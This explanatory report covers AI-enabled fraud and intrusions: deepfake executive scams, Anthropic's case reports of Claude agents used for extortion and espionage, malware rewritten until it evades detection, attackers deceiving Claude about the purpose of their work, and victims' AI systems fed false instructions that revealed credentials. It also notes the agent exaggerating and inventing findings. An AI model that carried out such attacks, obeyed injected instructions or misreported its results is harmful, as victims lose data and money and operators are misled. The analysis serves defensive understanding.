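The best-known fraud using deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) cost the British engineering firm Arup HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. South China Morning Post reported that the message asked for a secret transaction. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that the money was gone by the time police received a report on 29 January.

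Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images but said they had not compromised its internal systems, according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. The imitation worked on someone who had already suspected a scam. The video call seemed to him to confirm the message. Ringing the chief financial officer on a known number might have exposed the fraud.

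These accounts do not establish that an AI assistant played any part. A person could have written the first message, and the instructions the employee received during the conference could have been prerecorded. The case is strong evidence that fake colleagues on a screen can overcome suspicion, but it does not show that an AI could have answered his questions.

Such frauds were still rare in Hong Kong at the time. The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* reports that the city's security chief gave legislators that figure in June 2024, counting from the start of 2023. One case involved a gang suspected of using face-swapping software to apply for loans with stolen identities. A legislator's question, printed in the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, cited a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in a year, though such a rise can still leave a small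 total if the starting number was tiny.

### Fake executives and fake lawyers in 2026

*Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reported a loss of nearly €100 million at Fideuram, a private bank owned by Intesa Sanpaolo. The bank's chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer. An unfamiliar lawyer is easier to impersonate than a colleague because the victim doesn't know the real voice.

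On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over an alleged fraud of about $129 million that also involved a fake lawyer. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) says the scheme used fake voices and video. According to *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026), prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies and used AI to mimic chief executives. Police in Spain and Britain have arrested all three men, but no court has yet tried them.

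One alleged target was a New York investment bank, where an employee received an email in October 2024 in the chief executive's name about a confidential deal. It came with a non-disclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. Brinsa reports that the person playing the lawyer had a handwritten script, which included an answer in case the employee asked whether anyone else had signed the agreement. The employee approved a payment of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. If the charges are accurate, AI was used to imitate executives, while a person wrote at least some of the most important lines.

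## Computer intrusions, from writing code to carrying out the attack

A phishing email or a cloned voice may get an attacker a password, but the attacker must then log in, work out how the victim's network is arranged, find what is worth stealing and get it out unnoticed. An assistant can help with this work in two ways.

An AI assistant without safeguards can advise an attacker. The attacker asks it to explain an unfamiliar system or write malicious software (malware), then runs the code, reads the result and decides what to try next. The attack can go only as fast as the attacker works, and the attacker must understand the answers well enough to use them. Alternatively, an AI agent can carry out the attack itself. It runs commands on the victim's machines, reads the output and picks the next command, while the attacker checks in occasionally or deals with another victim.

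Scanning programs already found vulnerable machines in bulk, but a person then had to study each one, which kept such attacks from scaling. An AI assistant that gives advice reduces that work, and one that acts as an agent might remove most of it.

### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts whose activity they knew well enough to classify, so these are not a random sample of banned accounts, let alone of attackers in general. They matched 13,873 observations to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use at each stage of an intrusion.

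| What the account holder used AI for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Building malware | 67% |
| Hiding malicious files or code from detection | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 56% |
| Weakening a victim's security software | 55% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

The first figure rises to 69% if it includes other home-made attack tools as well as malware. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move through a victim's network, which usually means making decisions during a live break-in. Most attackers seem to have used Claude to prepare. Some may have used another company's model for the later stages, and Anthropic could not have seen that use.

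The shares don't measure autonomy directly. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the telecoms company's yearly study of security incidents, used an earlier version of the same data and explains that the data covers both writing code for a task and having an agent carry the task out. An account could therefore count towards the 56% because Claude wrote a data-stealing program that somebody else ran.

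Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Many risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in any one makes the whole score zero. With addition, someone who builds working malware still gets a score even if investigators know of no victim. The score shows how much concern a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

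The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of this. Requests also shifted modestly away from phishing and building malware, toward work that implies the attacker is already inside a network. But the late stages of an intrusion remained a small part of the activity all year.

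"Medium or higher" is also less alarming than it sounds. Fewer than 1% of the 793 attackers in the version that Verizon used, which ran up to February 2026, were rated high or critical. The two publications describe the rating differently, so their categories may not match exactly. If they roughly match, nearly all of the rise came from accounts moving from low to medium.

Guru and colleagues also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing. A set of accounts chosen for their detail can't show this, because the size of the set depends on how many accounts the investigators could document.

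An attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. This fits the idea that AI lets less skilled people attempt more dangerous things. But investigators had to judge skill largely from what people did online, and inaccurate judgements would also weaken the correlation.

### The extortion of at least 17 organisations

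The case reports describe attackers who gave AI much more to do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent to steal data and demand money to keep it private. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

Claude scanned thousands of possible entry points, helped during the break-ins and reworked malware that security software had caught. It then read the stolen financial records to suggest to the criminal how much each victim might pay, and wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's figures and threatened trouble with regulators. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally higher. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

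The criminal set the aim, supplied a written guide to preferred methods and directed the attacks. How much Claude decided is less clear. The August report says Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take. Three months later, Anthropic compared this case with a newer one and wrote that people had been "very much still in the loop". Both descriptions can be true, since a person can approve a plan that a machine proposed, but how autonomous Claude seems depends heavily on what the writer compares the case with.

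### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In the newer case, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed that it broke into a handful.

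The group built software that divided each attack into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. People entered a target, and Claude scouted it and looked for weaknesses. A person had to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go further into the network, and the final choice of data to take. The group also had to mislead Claude about the purpose of the work.

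Anthropic gives two examples of how the work was divided. Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Later, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Claude therefore worked roughly 18 to 30 minutes for each minute the operator spent. At that ratio, one person could in principle supervise about twenty intrusions at once, but only if the reviews never coincided and nothing went wrong.

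Anthropic's best-known figure is that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which at times came several a second, too fast for someone typing, but it doesn't explain how it turned these into a percentage. The figure also doesn't account for how important each task was. A few minutes spent choosing a ministry to attack may matter more than hours of scanning.

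Claude's mistakes slowed the group down. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. People had to check what it reported, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group relied mostly on ordinary, publicly available security tools. Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 of the catalogued methods, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk attackers. It stood out because its software used the result of each step in an attack to start the next, without anyone typing a new request.

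### The cases of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that all sorts of attackers had adopted this way of working, helped by free software that does much of the same coordination. The report covers operations Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

One was a Russian-speaking espionage group, which Anthropic connects with the state-linked hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including government ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. It stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

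The group used AI at every stage, from scouting to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and kept rewriting it until none did. Defenders normally slow attackers by learning to recognise their tools, so automatic rewriting could make each new detection rule less useful. Anthropic says attackers can now, "at least in theory", rewrite malware faster than defenders can respond. People still chose each target and adjusted the agents' instructions, but scheduled programs renewed stolen access and collected victims' files automatically.

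Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, who also used a victim's stolen AI access, were less selective. One of them used software to download 1.8 million phone apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside by mistake. The criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. Another break-in went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third, a criminal collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

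These criminals typically gave the AI a general goal, such as getting data from a list of targets, and left the details to it. Anthropic says they often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. They kept control of the extortion and the sale of stolen data.

The French-speaking activist who got into at least 14 of 42 political and media targets worked alone. AI agents scouted websites, reviewed code and checked each other's findings. With Claude's help, the activist developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw and used it against at least four sites. Agents copied about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The activist combined these records with tens of millions of rows from older leaks and put a search engine on the dark web that let anyone search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.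 The activist chose the victims and decided to expose them, but Claude did much of the engineering that made exposure on this scale possible.

Another espionage operation, run by Chinese speakers, included two undergraduates and targeted roughly fifty organisations. Its AI agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, even when the operators were away. One automated process found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The operators developed the system, used its results and stepped in during break-ins.

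In all these cases, people were still responsible for choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. Anthropic warns against treating the AI's autonomy as a measure of harm, because people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

### Why the cases look more autonomous than the accounts

In the account study, 54 people used Claude to move through networks, or about one account in fifteen. At most, then, one account in fifteen let an agent do this unsupervised, though the case reports alone might suggest that attackers have handed intrusions over to machines.

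Much of the difference comes from how the cases were selected. Anthropic picked them for being notable, so they over-represent attackers who got an agent to do something new. Someone who asked Claude to tidy up a piece of malware would count in the study of 832 accounts but would never get a case report. The cases show what attackers can do with AI, but the accounts are a better, though still rough, guide to what they usually do.

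Part of the difference may be real change, since the account study ended in March 2026, the newest cases run to August, and models improved in between. Nobody has published a similar count for the later months.

### Doubts about the company's evidence

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells AI models and has an interest in how dangerous and useful people think they are. It ends its report on the Chinese campaign by urging security teams to use AI for defence. But it also reports that its safeguards failed, sometimes for weeks, which reflects badly on its products. Commercial interest seems more likely to have influenced which cases Anthropic chose and its use of words like "unprecedented" than to have led it to invent attacks.

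Outsiders also had little to check at first. The November 2025 report named no victims and included no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other investigators could compare with their own records. Anthropic said it had notified authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but none of that was public. The September 2026 report gives outsiders more to check, listing such traces for several groups. It also points to a Microsoft report from July on the Russian group's method of attacking hotel guests through their Wi-Fi. Microsoft's report supports the claim that these attacks happened, but only Anthropic can see what Claude contributed to them.

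The model's errors are a more technical reason for doubt. An agent that invents passwords wastes its operator's time, and a long attack gives it many chances to go wrong. But errors matter less when a computer can check the result, as it can for many steps in an intrusion, such as testing whether a password opens an account. Attackers in the 2026 cases built such checks into their systems. The Chinese-speaking operators' agents tried attacks on laboratory copies of a product until one worked, and a Russian-speaking criminal group had its software retest every finding. It is harder to check whether a stolen document is valuable, and people still reviewed those results.

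Uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, is the hardest thing to establish from case reports. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it had agents. Nobody knows how long the people behind a three-hour break-in would have needed without AI. Anthropic says that such operations would have needed teams of skilled people only a year earlier, which is a reasonable judgement by experienced investigators rather than a measurement. Measuring uplift takes an experiment in which some people have AI and others don't.

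### Novices with and without AI

The research organisation RAND ran such an experiment for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to leading assistants of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish.

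AI made little clear difference. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these speed differences could be due to chance.

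The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Suppose that all 157 participants had been novices, with about 78 in each group and a completion rate near 50%. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 78) ≈ 0.16

or 16 points either way. With fewer novices the margin would be wider still, so even an 18-point gain is only weak evidence. Most of the novices' advantage came in the first steps of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, and did less to help them with each later task.

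Safeguards also slowed some participants down. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Because the trial tested assistants with their ordinary safeguards, an assistant of the same ability without them might have helped more.

Results from a hacking competition suggest that AI can hold less skilled attackers back. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day event in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams solved more with AI, but less skilled teams did worse with it. AI use was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the less skilled teams may explain why those using AI did worse.

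Within months, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the challenges from the RAND trial to a coding agent running two Claude models available in April 2026 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved every one in under an hour, including those that nearly all the human participants had failed with up to eight hours. The total cost was less than $20. The researchers used simple instructions that required no knowledge of security, and stepped in mainly when a program got stuck.

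This is strong evidence that the trial's reassuring result is out of date, but it doesn't measure uplift. No novices took part, and the researchers presumably knew when a stuck program needed attention. They also changed two things at once, replacing older models with newer ones and a chat window with an agent that could act. The agent probably mattered a great deal, because people in the trial had to understand each answer and carry it out themselves. In at least one case, a model also saved time by building on progress another model had left on the target system.

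The simulated systems had known weaknesses and nobody defending them. Sperisen and colleagues say that tests without active defenders no longer reveal enough about AI's abilities. They still think unskilled people will soon be able to break into many systems whose owners have not fixed known flaws, if they can't already. This seems plausible, because many real systems aren't closely watched either.

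### How quickly agents are improving

AISI tests what agents can do without a human partner. It estimates how long each of its security tasks would take an expert, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could manage tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an estimate from February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If H₀ is the length at the start, the length after t months is

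H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t / 4.7)

which gives a nearly sixfold increase in a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would give a little under threefold. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did better than even the faster trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could no longer tell where their limits were.

These numbers are approximate. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also limited how much computation each model could use to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

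A more realistic test uses a simulated company network, on which an attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, six successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. But finishing even once shows that a model can keep a long attack going without a person correcting its errors. In November 2025, Anthropic had stressed that models were weak at this.

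AISI started the models inside a network that nobody was defending. The test therefore did not cover breaking in or avoiding detection, both of which real attackers worry about. Most attackers also could not use the strongest model, Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had restricted access to it.

Restrictions on the strongest models delay misuse, and the lag between closed and open-weight models gives some idea of how long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on its security tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

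The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest leading models. This is compatible with a lag of only four to seven months. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model that far behind can manage tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, and that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. An attacker who accepts a somewhat weaker model can therefore avoid both refusals and monitoring.

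### What break-ins show

Tests show what AI could do to a simulated network, while Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Its data came from nearly a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. The breach records can serve as an independent check on Anthropic, but the section on attackers' use of AI can't, because it relies on Anthropic's data.

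Breach figures show no obvious effect of AI on phishing. In Anthropic's data, phishing was the most common way of getting in that attackers worked on with AI, at 44%, but the share of breaches that began with phishing had barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may have improved the language of less experienced groups without making their emails succeed more often against organisations. However, the share would also have stayed steady if phishing had grown at the same rate as everything else.

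Break-ins through software flaws increased to 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen passwords, at 13%, as the most common way in. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for the report, says attackers are using AI to cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. AI may well have contributed, since 32% of the AI-assisted ways in involved software flaws. But the report also offers a simpler explanation. Organisations had more flaws to fix and were slower to fix them, which would have led to more break-ins even if no attacker had used AI. The typical organisation had 50% more critical flaws to fix than a year earlier. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%, and the typical time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

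Verizon also found that attackers mostly used AI for familiar methods. Analysts already knew of 55 pieces of malware that used the typical AI-assisted method, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a method with at most one known example. Anthropic says attackers in its 2026 cases also relied on familiar methods (stolen passwords, unfixed flaws and phishing), and that the main change was how little labour the attacks took.

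Verizon's breach data end in October 2025, before the models that solved the RAND challenges came out. The data are good evidence that AI had not transformed intrusions by then, but they can't show whether it has since.

### When the AI belongs to the victim

Some attacks rely mainly on the victim's own AI. Anthropic reports that several attackers fed false instructions to services that connect customers to AI models, and so stole the keys those services used.

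In principle, an attacker needs no AI assistant to do this, because the weakness is in an AI system that the victim has already connected to their own secrets.

Criminals can also use their own AI and the victim's in the same attack. The group that attacked about thirty AI companies in 2026 used its own agents to look for ways in. But Anthropic reports that the group got its first set of credentials by feeding false instructions to an AI company's automated testing system, which then revealed them. Stronger safeguards on the attackers' assistant might have slowed their search, but the victim's system would still have revealed its credentials to anyone who worked out what instructions to give it.

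## What changes when tailoring costs almost nothing

Before AI assistants, writing a personal letter to a stranger took a scammer time, and most strangers weren't worth it. An assistant can write the letter for a few cents. How much this changes depends on how often such letters succeed and how much money the scammer keeps after paying everyone else involved.

### Profit per target

An attacker's expected profit from one target is

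π = p × V − c

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is the value of a success to the attacker, and c is the cost of the attempt, including the attacker's time. This is an average over many targets, most of whom yield nothing. An attempt is worth making if π is above zero, which means that

V > c / p

Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds. If each attempt takes $3.50 of someone's time, the attacker loses money on anyone who would yield less than $350. If each attempt costs 3 cents, that threshold drops to $3, so people who would yield $50 or $200 become worth attacking, even though they are no richer or more gullible than before.

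Cheaper tailoring matters much less for rich targets. If a scam could take a million dollars from a company, a 1% chance of success is worth $10,000 to the criminal, who would have spent an afternoon on the email anyway. It matters most for people who used to be safe because scamming them would have earned too little to justify that time.

### What a click cost in Braunschweig

The university trial by Czybik and colleagues provides real costs for this model. They spent $20 on web searches and estimated that renting a graphics processor for about 50 hours, at $2 an hour, would cost another $100. The total of $120 for 4,010 tailored emails comes to about 3 cents each. The researcher who tailored emails by hand took seven minutes over each one, which would cost $3.50 at an illustrative wage of $30 an hour.

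People clicked more often on the emails tailored by hand, which narrows the gap in cost per click. But an attacker could also have sent everybody a generic email for almost nothing, so the more useful figure is the cost of each click that tailoring adds:

cost per extra click = c / (click rate of tailored emails − click rate of generic emails)

The table gives this cost twice. The first version compares tailored emails with all the generic ones (3.9% clicked). The second is fairer because it uses only generic emails sent to people who had public information online, as the recipients of tailored emails did (5.9% clicked).

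| | Tailored by AI | Tailored by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per email | $0.03 | $3.50 |
| Cost per click | $0.29 | $14.44 |
| Cost per extra click, against all generic emails | $0.47 | $17.24 |
| Cost per extra click, against generic emails to similar people | $0.66 | $19.03 |

The fairer comparison raises the cost of each extra click from AI by about 40%, to 66 cents, but AI remains far cheaper than the researcher. This is true even if luck inflated the AI's measured results. The true gain from AI tailoring among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 6.8 percentage points, which puts the cost of an extra click between 44 cents and $1.30. A person who wrote as well and as fast as the researcher would have to work for about $1 an hour to match the AI's 66 cents.

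The AI emails in the trial got about 144 more clicks than generic ones by the fairer comparison. Using the overall generic click rate overstates the gain, putting it at about 205.

Even at these costs, writing by hand still makes sense for some attackers. On the same list of people, the researcher's emails would get about 14 more clicks per hundred than the AI's, and each extra click would cost about $25. That is too much for an attacker hoping to take $100 from each victim, but trivial for one trying to get into a company's payments department, where there may be only ten people to write to.

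The $120 doesn't include the time Czybik and colleagues spent building the system or the cost of sending the emails. They also mention a budget of $150 for 3,310 people, about 4.5 cents each. Using that figure would raise the AI costs in the table by half but wouldn't change the comparison with writing emails by hand.

In a 2024 article for Harvard Business Review, Heiding and colleagues claimed that automation cuts the cost of phishing by more than 95%. The Braunschweig figures support a cut of that size, at least in the cost of writing tailored emails. They do not support the article's further claim that tailored emails now cost no more than mass mailings, because the cost of AI tailoring, though low per email, still rises in proportion to the number of targets. Ten million tailored emails at 3 cents each would cost $300,000, whereas the ten-millionth copy of a bulk email costs almost nothing.

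### Why crude emails paid

In his 2012 paper, Herley argued that absurd emails about West African fortunes save scammers from long conversations with people who will never pay. The argument starts from a simple calculation. Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of working on someone who never pays. Working on everybody is profitable if d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C, which means that

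d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people would pay, each of them has to bring in 99 times what the scammer loses on a failure for the scammer to break even. Herley thought the share for this scam was far lower, perhaps one in 10,000 or fewer. He therefore expected a more believable email to attract more replies and more victims but make less money.

That argument depends on conversations being expensive. Suppose each victim pays $2,000. An absurd email gets 100 replies, and five of those people pay. A believable email gets 10,000 replies, and 20 people pay. The numbers are invented, but they show how the choice between the two emails can reverse:

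| Cost of each conversation | Profit from the absurd email | Profit from the believable email |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (a person replies) | $8,000 | −$160,000 |
| $0.20 (an AI replies) | $9,980 | $38,000 |

The believable email loses the scammer a lot of money when people have to answer the replies, because 9,980 people take up the scammer's time and pay nothing. If an AI answers instead, those conversations cost about $2,000 in total, and the scammer makes more money by fooling more people at the start. If scammers respond to these incentives, obvious absurdity should become a less common warning sign.

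One of Herley's examples shows how many more people a scammer would approach if failed attempts cost less. In it, 1% of the population would pay, and the scammer can identify them fairly well but not perfectly. When a victim brings in nine times the cost of a failure, the most profitable plan is to approach 34% of the people who would pay and 1.3% of everyone else. If the cost of a failure fell to one-eleventh and nothing else changed, those shares would rise to 82% and 18% in the same model. The scammer would get about 2.4 times as many victims but approach more than eleven times as many people, so most of the additional attempts would be wasted on people who never pay.

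Tailoring could also weaken the protection that comes from people being vulnerable to different scams. Herley calculated what happens if potential victims fall into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different scam. The scammer has to run a separate, less profitable campaign for each group, which in his example reduces the number of victims 17-fold. An assistant can cover all the groups in one campaign by choosing a different story for each recipient, though it still has to work out which story suits whom.

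Scammers would still do some screening if AI wrote their messages. The romance-baiting workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed dropped people who seemed poor or sceptical, because building trust takes weeks of labour. An AI could keep talking to unpromising targets with little human effort, but the skilled person who takes over to extract the money would still have limited time. The scammer would then screen people just before that handover, based on everything they had revealed in the conversation, which is much more informative than their reaction to one email.

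### When spear phishing runs at a loss

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) estimated how profitable phishing clicks might be for criminals. The paper is an earlier version of their study of 101 volunteers and uses its click rates.

The calculation values a successful attack at $136, an industry estimate. It uses conversion rates from legitimate online marketing for the share of clicks that lead to a payment: 0.6% in the worst-performing industry, 2.35% at the median and 7.9% in the best. A click is then worth about 82 cents, $3.20 or $10.74. The attacker's expected profit is the expected income minus the small costs of sending emails and running the AI, and minus the wage the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job, either $34.55 an hour in the United States or $5.47 in Russia.

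The table gives the estimated profit per hour of the attacker's time. A negative figure means the attacker would have earned more in an ordinary job.

| Wage and share of clicks that pay | Generic email | Human experts | AI checked by a person | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wage, 0.6% | −$34.2 | −$33.7 | −$24.6 | −$11.2 |
| US wage, 2.35% | −$33.1 | −$31.1 | $7.4 | $65.7 |
| US wage, 7.9% | −$29.6 | −$22.9 | $108.8 | $309.6 |
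| Russian wage, 0.6% | −$5.1 | −$4.6 | $4.5 | $17.9 |
| Russian wage, 2.35% | −$4.0 | −$2.0 | $36.5 | $94.8 |
| Russian wage, 7.9% | −$0.6 | $6.1 | $137.9 | $338.6 |

Fully automated emails lose money in only one case, when few clicks lead to payment and the attacker could otherwise earn a US wage. They lose money there only because the calculation includes the cost of a minute of human time for every email, although the paper says elsewhere that full automation needs none. Without that minute, each email would make a profit of about 39 cents.

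The click rate matters more. If it is the 10.4% from Braunschweig rather than the volunteers' 54%, AI alone loses money in three of the six cases. At US wages it loses about $32 an hour if 0.6% of clicks bring in money, and $18 if 2.35% do. At Russian wages it loses about $3 an hour in the worst case and makes about $11 at the median. Automated spear phishing would still be profitable for many attackers, but the profit would be far from guaranteed.

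The comparison with human experts is less reliable. Heiding and colleagues counted half an hour of work for each expert email, although the experts wrote a single email and sent it to everyone in their group of recipients. Spreading that half-hour over 25 recipients would turn the experts' loss of $31 an hour, at US wages and the median payment rate, into a profit of about $52, close to the AI's $66. The experts' method works only for groups with something in common, but for such groups the estimates greatly exaggerate AI's advantage.

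The estimates for generic email have the same flaw. They assume 15 minutes of work for every message, so generic phishing is never profitable, even at Russian wages. In practice, bulk phishers spread the work of writing over millions of messages.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated that building an AI phishing system would take 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. To recover this, an attacker at Russian wages would need to target 2,859 people if 7.9% of clicks led to a payment, 10,213 at the median rate and 54,123 if only 0.6% of clicks did. With the Braunschweig click rate, the median figure rises to roughly 84,000, and in the worst case the attacker never breaks even. However, today's coding agents could probably build much of the system in far less than 260 hours, and a criminal who rented it out, as sellers of phishing kits do, could spread the cost among many customers.

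Heiding and colleagues say these estimates probably overstate profits for every method, because none of them includes the time needed to turn a click into money.

Whether the Braunschweig costs are worth paying depends on the value of a click. If a click is worth $3.20, an attacker profits by paying 66 cents for an extra one but loses money by paying $19. If a click is worth only 82 cents, AI tailoring barely covers its cost, and it loses money if the true gain in clicks is near the bottom of the plausible range. An attacker who earns that little per click might do just as well with a generic email.

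### Coerced labour and the cost of cashing out

The calculations so far compare AI with people who could earn a normal wage. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to an AI model.

No published figures show what a trafficked worker costs a compound. The operators have to house, feed and guard their workers and secure protection from local authorities. They recover some of the expense by charging workers inflated prices for amenities, and one insider described a bill for "breathing seaside air". Some compounds may well obtain labour for less than $1 an hour, the rate at which a person could match AI in Braunschweig, but their workers would be less skilled than a phishing researcher.

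It is unclear whether falling AI prices have changed this. Gressel and colleagues expected cheaper access to speed up automation, but their interviews ended in 2025 and nobody seems to have published a newer comparison. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The Poipet scam network was still recruiting people to chat, while the Chinese dating-app company left most of the chatting to AI.

The insiders compared the cost of workers with the price of commercial models, but a syndicate might pay much less if it ran an open-weight model itself or used stolen API keys. Syndicates may also consider more than price. Gressel and colleagues point out that automated operations are harder for police to raid because they need no large buildings full of workers, so a syndicate might automate while captives were still cheaper. Or it might keep some workers after AI became cheaper, because they can appear on video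 calls.

Scammers who can converse with victims at almost no cost still have to get the money out of the victims' accounts and into their own hands. Herley noted that thieves who emptied bank accounts needed accomplices. Cryptocurrency makes moving the money easier because payments cross borders almost instantly. But investigators can trace many of these payments and sometimes freeze the funds, so scammers need help hiding where the money came from.

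That help is itself a large business. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports an estimate by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it through nearly 1,800 active wallets (cryptocurrency accounts). These figures cover all kinds of crime and measure the money laundered rather than the fees scammers paid.

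Even a modest money-laundering fee would affect an attacker's profit more than any further fall in AI prices. With the Braunschweig click rate, a 2.35% chance that a click leads to a payment and a $136 payoff, each AI-tailored email brings in about 33 cents on average. Making the AI free would save the attacker 3 cents per email. If launderers kept a fifth of the money, an illustrative assumption, they would take nearly 7 cents.

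One trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a fake investment platform cost a little over $200, a small expense for an operation that takes tens of thousands of dollars from some victims. Scam compounds also paid $70 to $100 for each identity they used to set up social media profiles. The Braunschweig system could tailor more than 2,000 emails for $70. As writing gets cheaper, such purchases make up a growing share of a scammer's costs, so further improvements in AI alone become less likely to make scams much cheaper.

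### Do scams that buy AI earn more?

None of these models shows whether criminals who use AI make more money. The most widely quoted evidence comes from Chainalysis. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), given to a US Senate committee in January, reports that scams linked to sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for other scams.

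Burns Koven, who heads the company's cyber threat intelligence team, also reported that scams linked to AI sellers had median daily revenue of $4,838, compared with $518 for the others, and received an average of 35.1 payments a day, compared with 3.89. She interpreted this as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* went further and attributed the figures to generative AI removing the old limit on how many people a scam network could handle.

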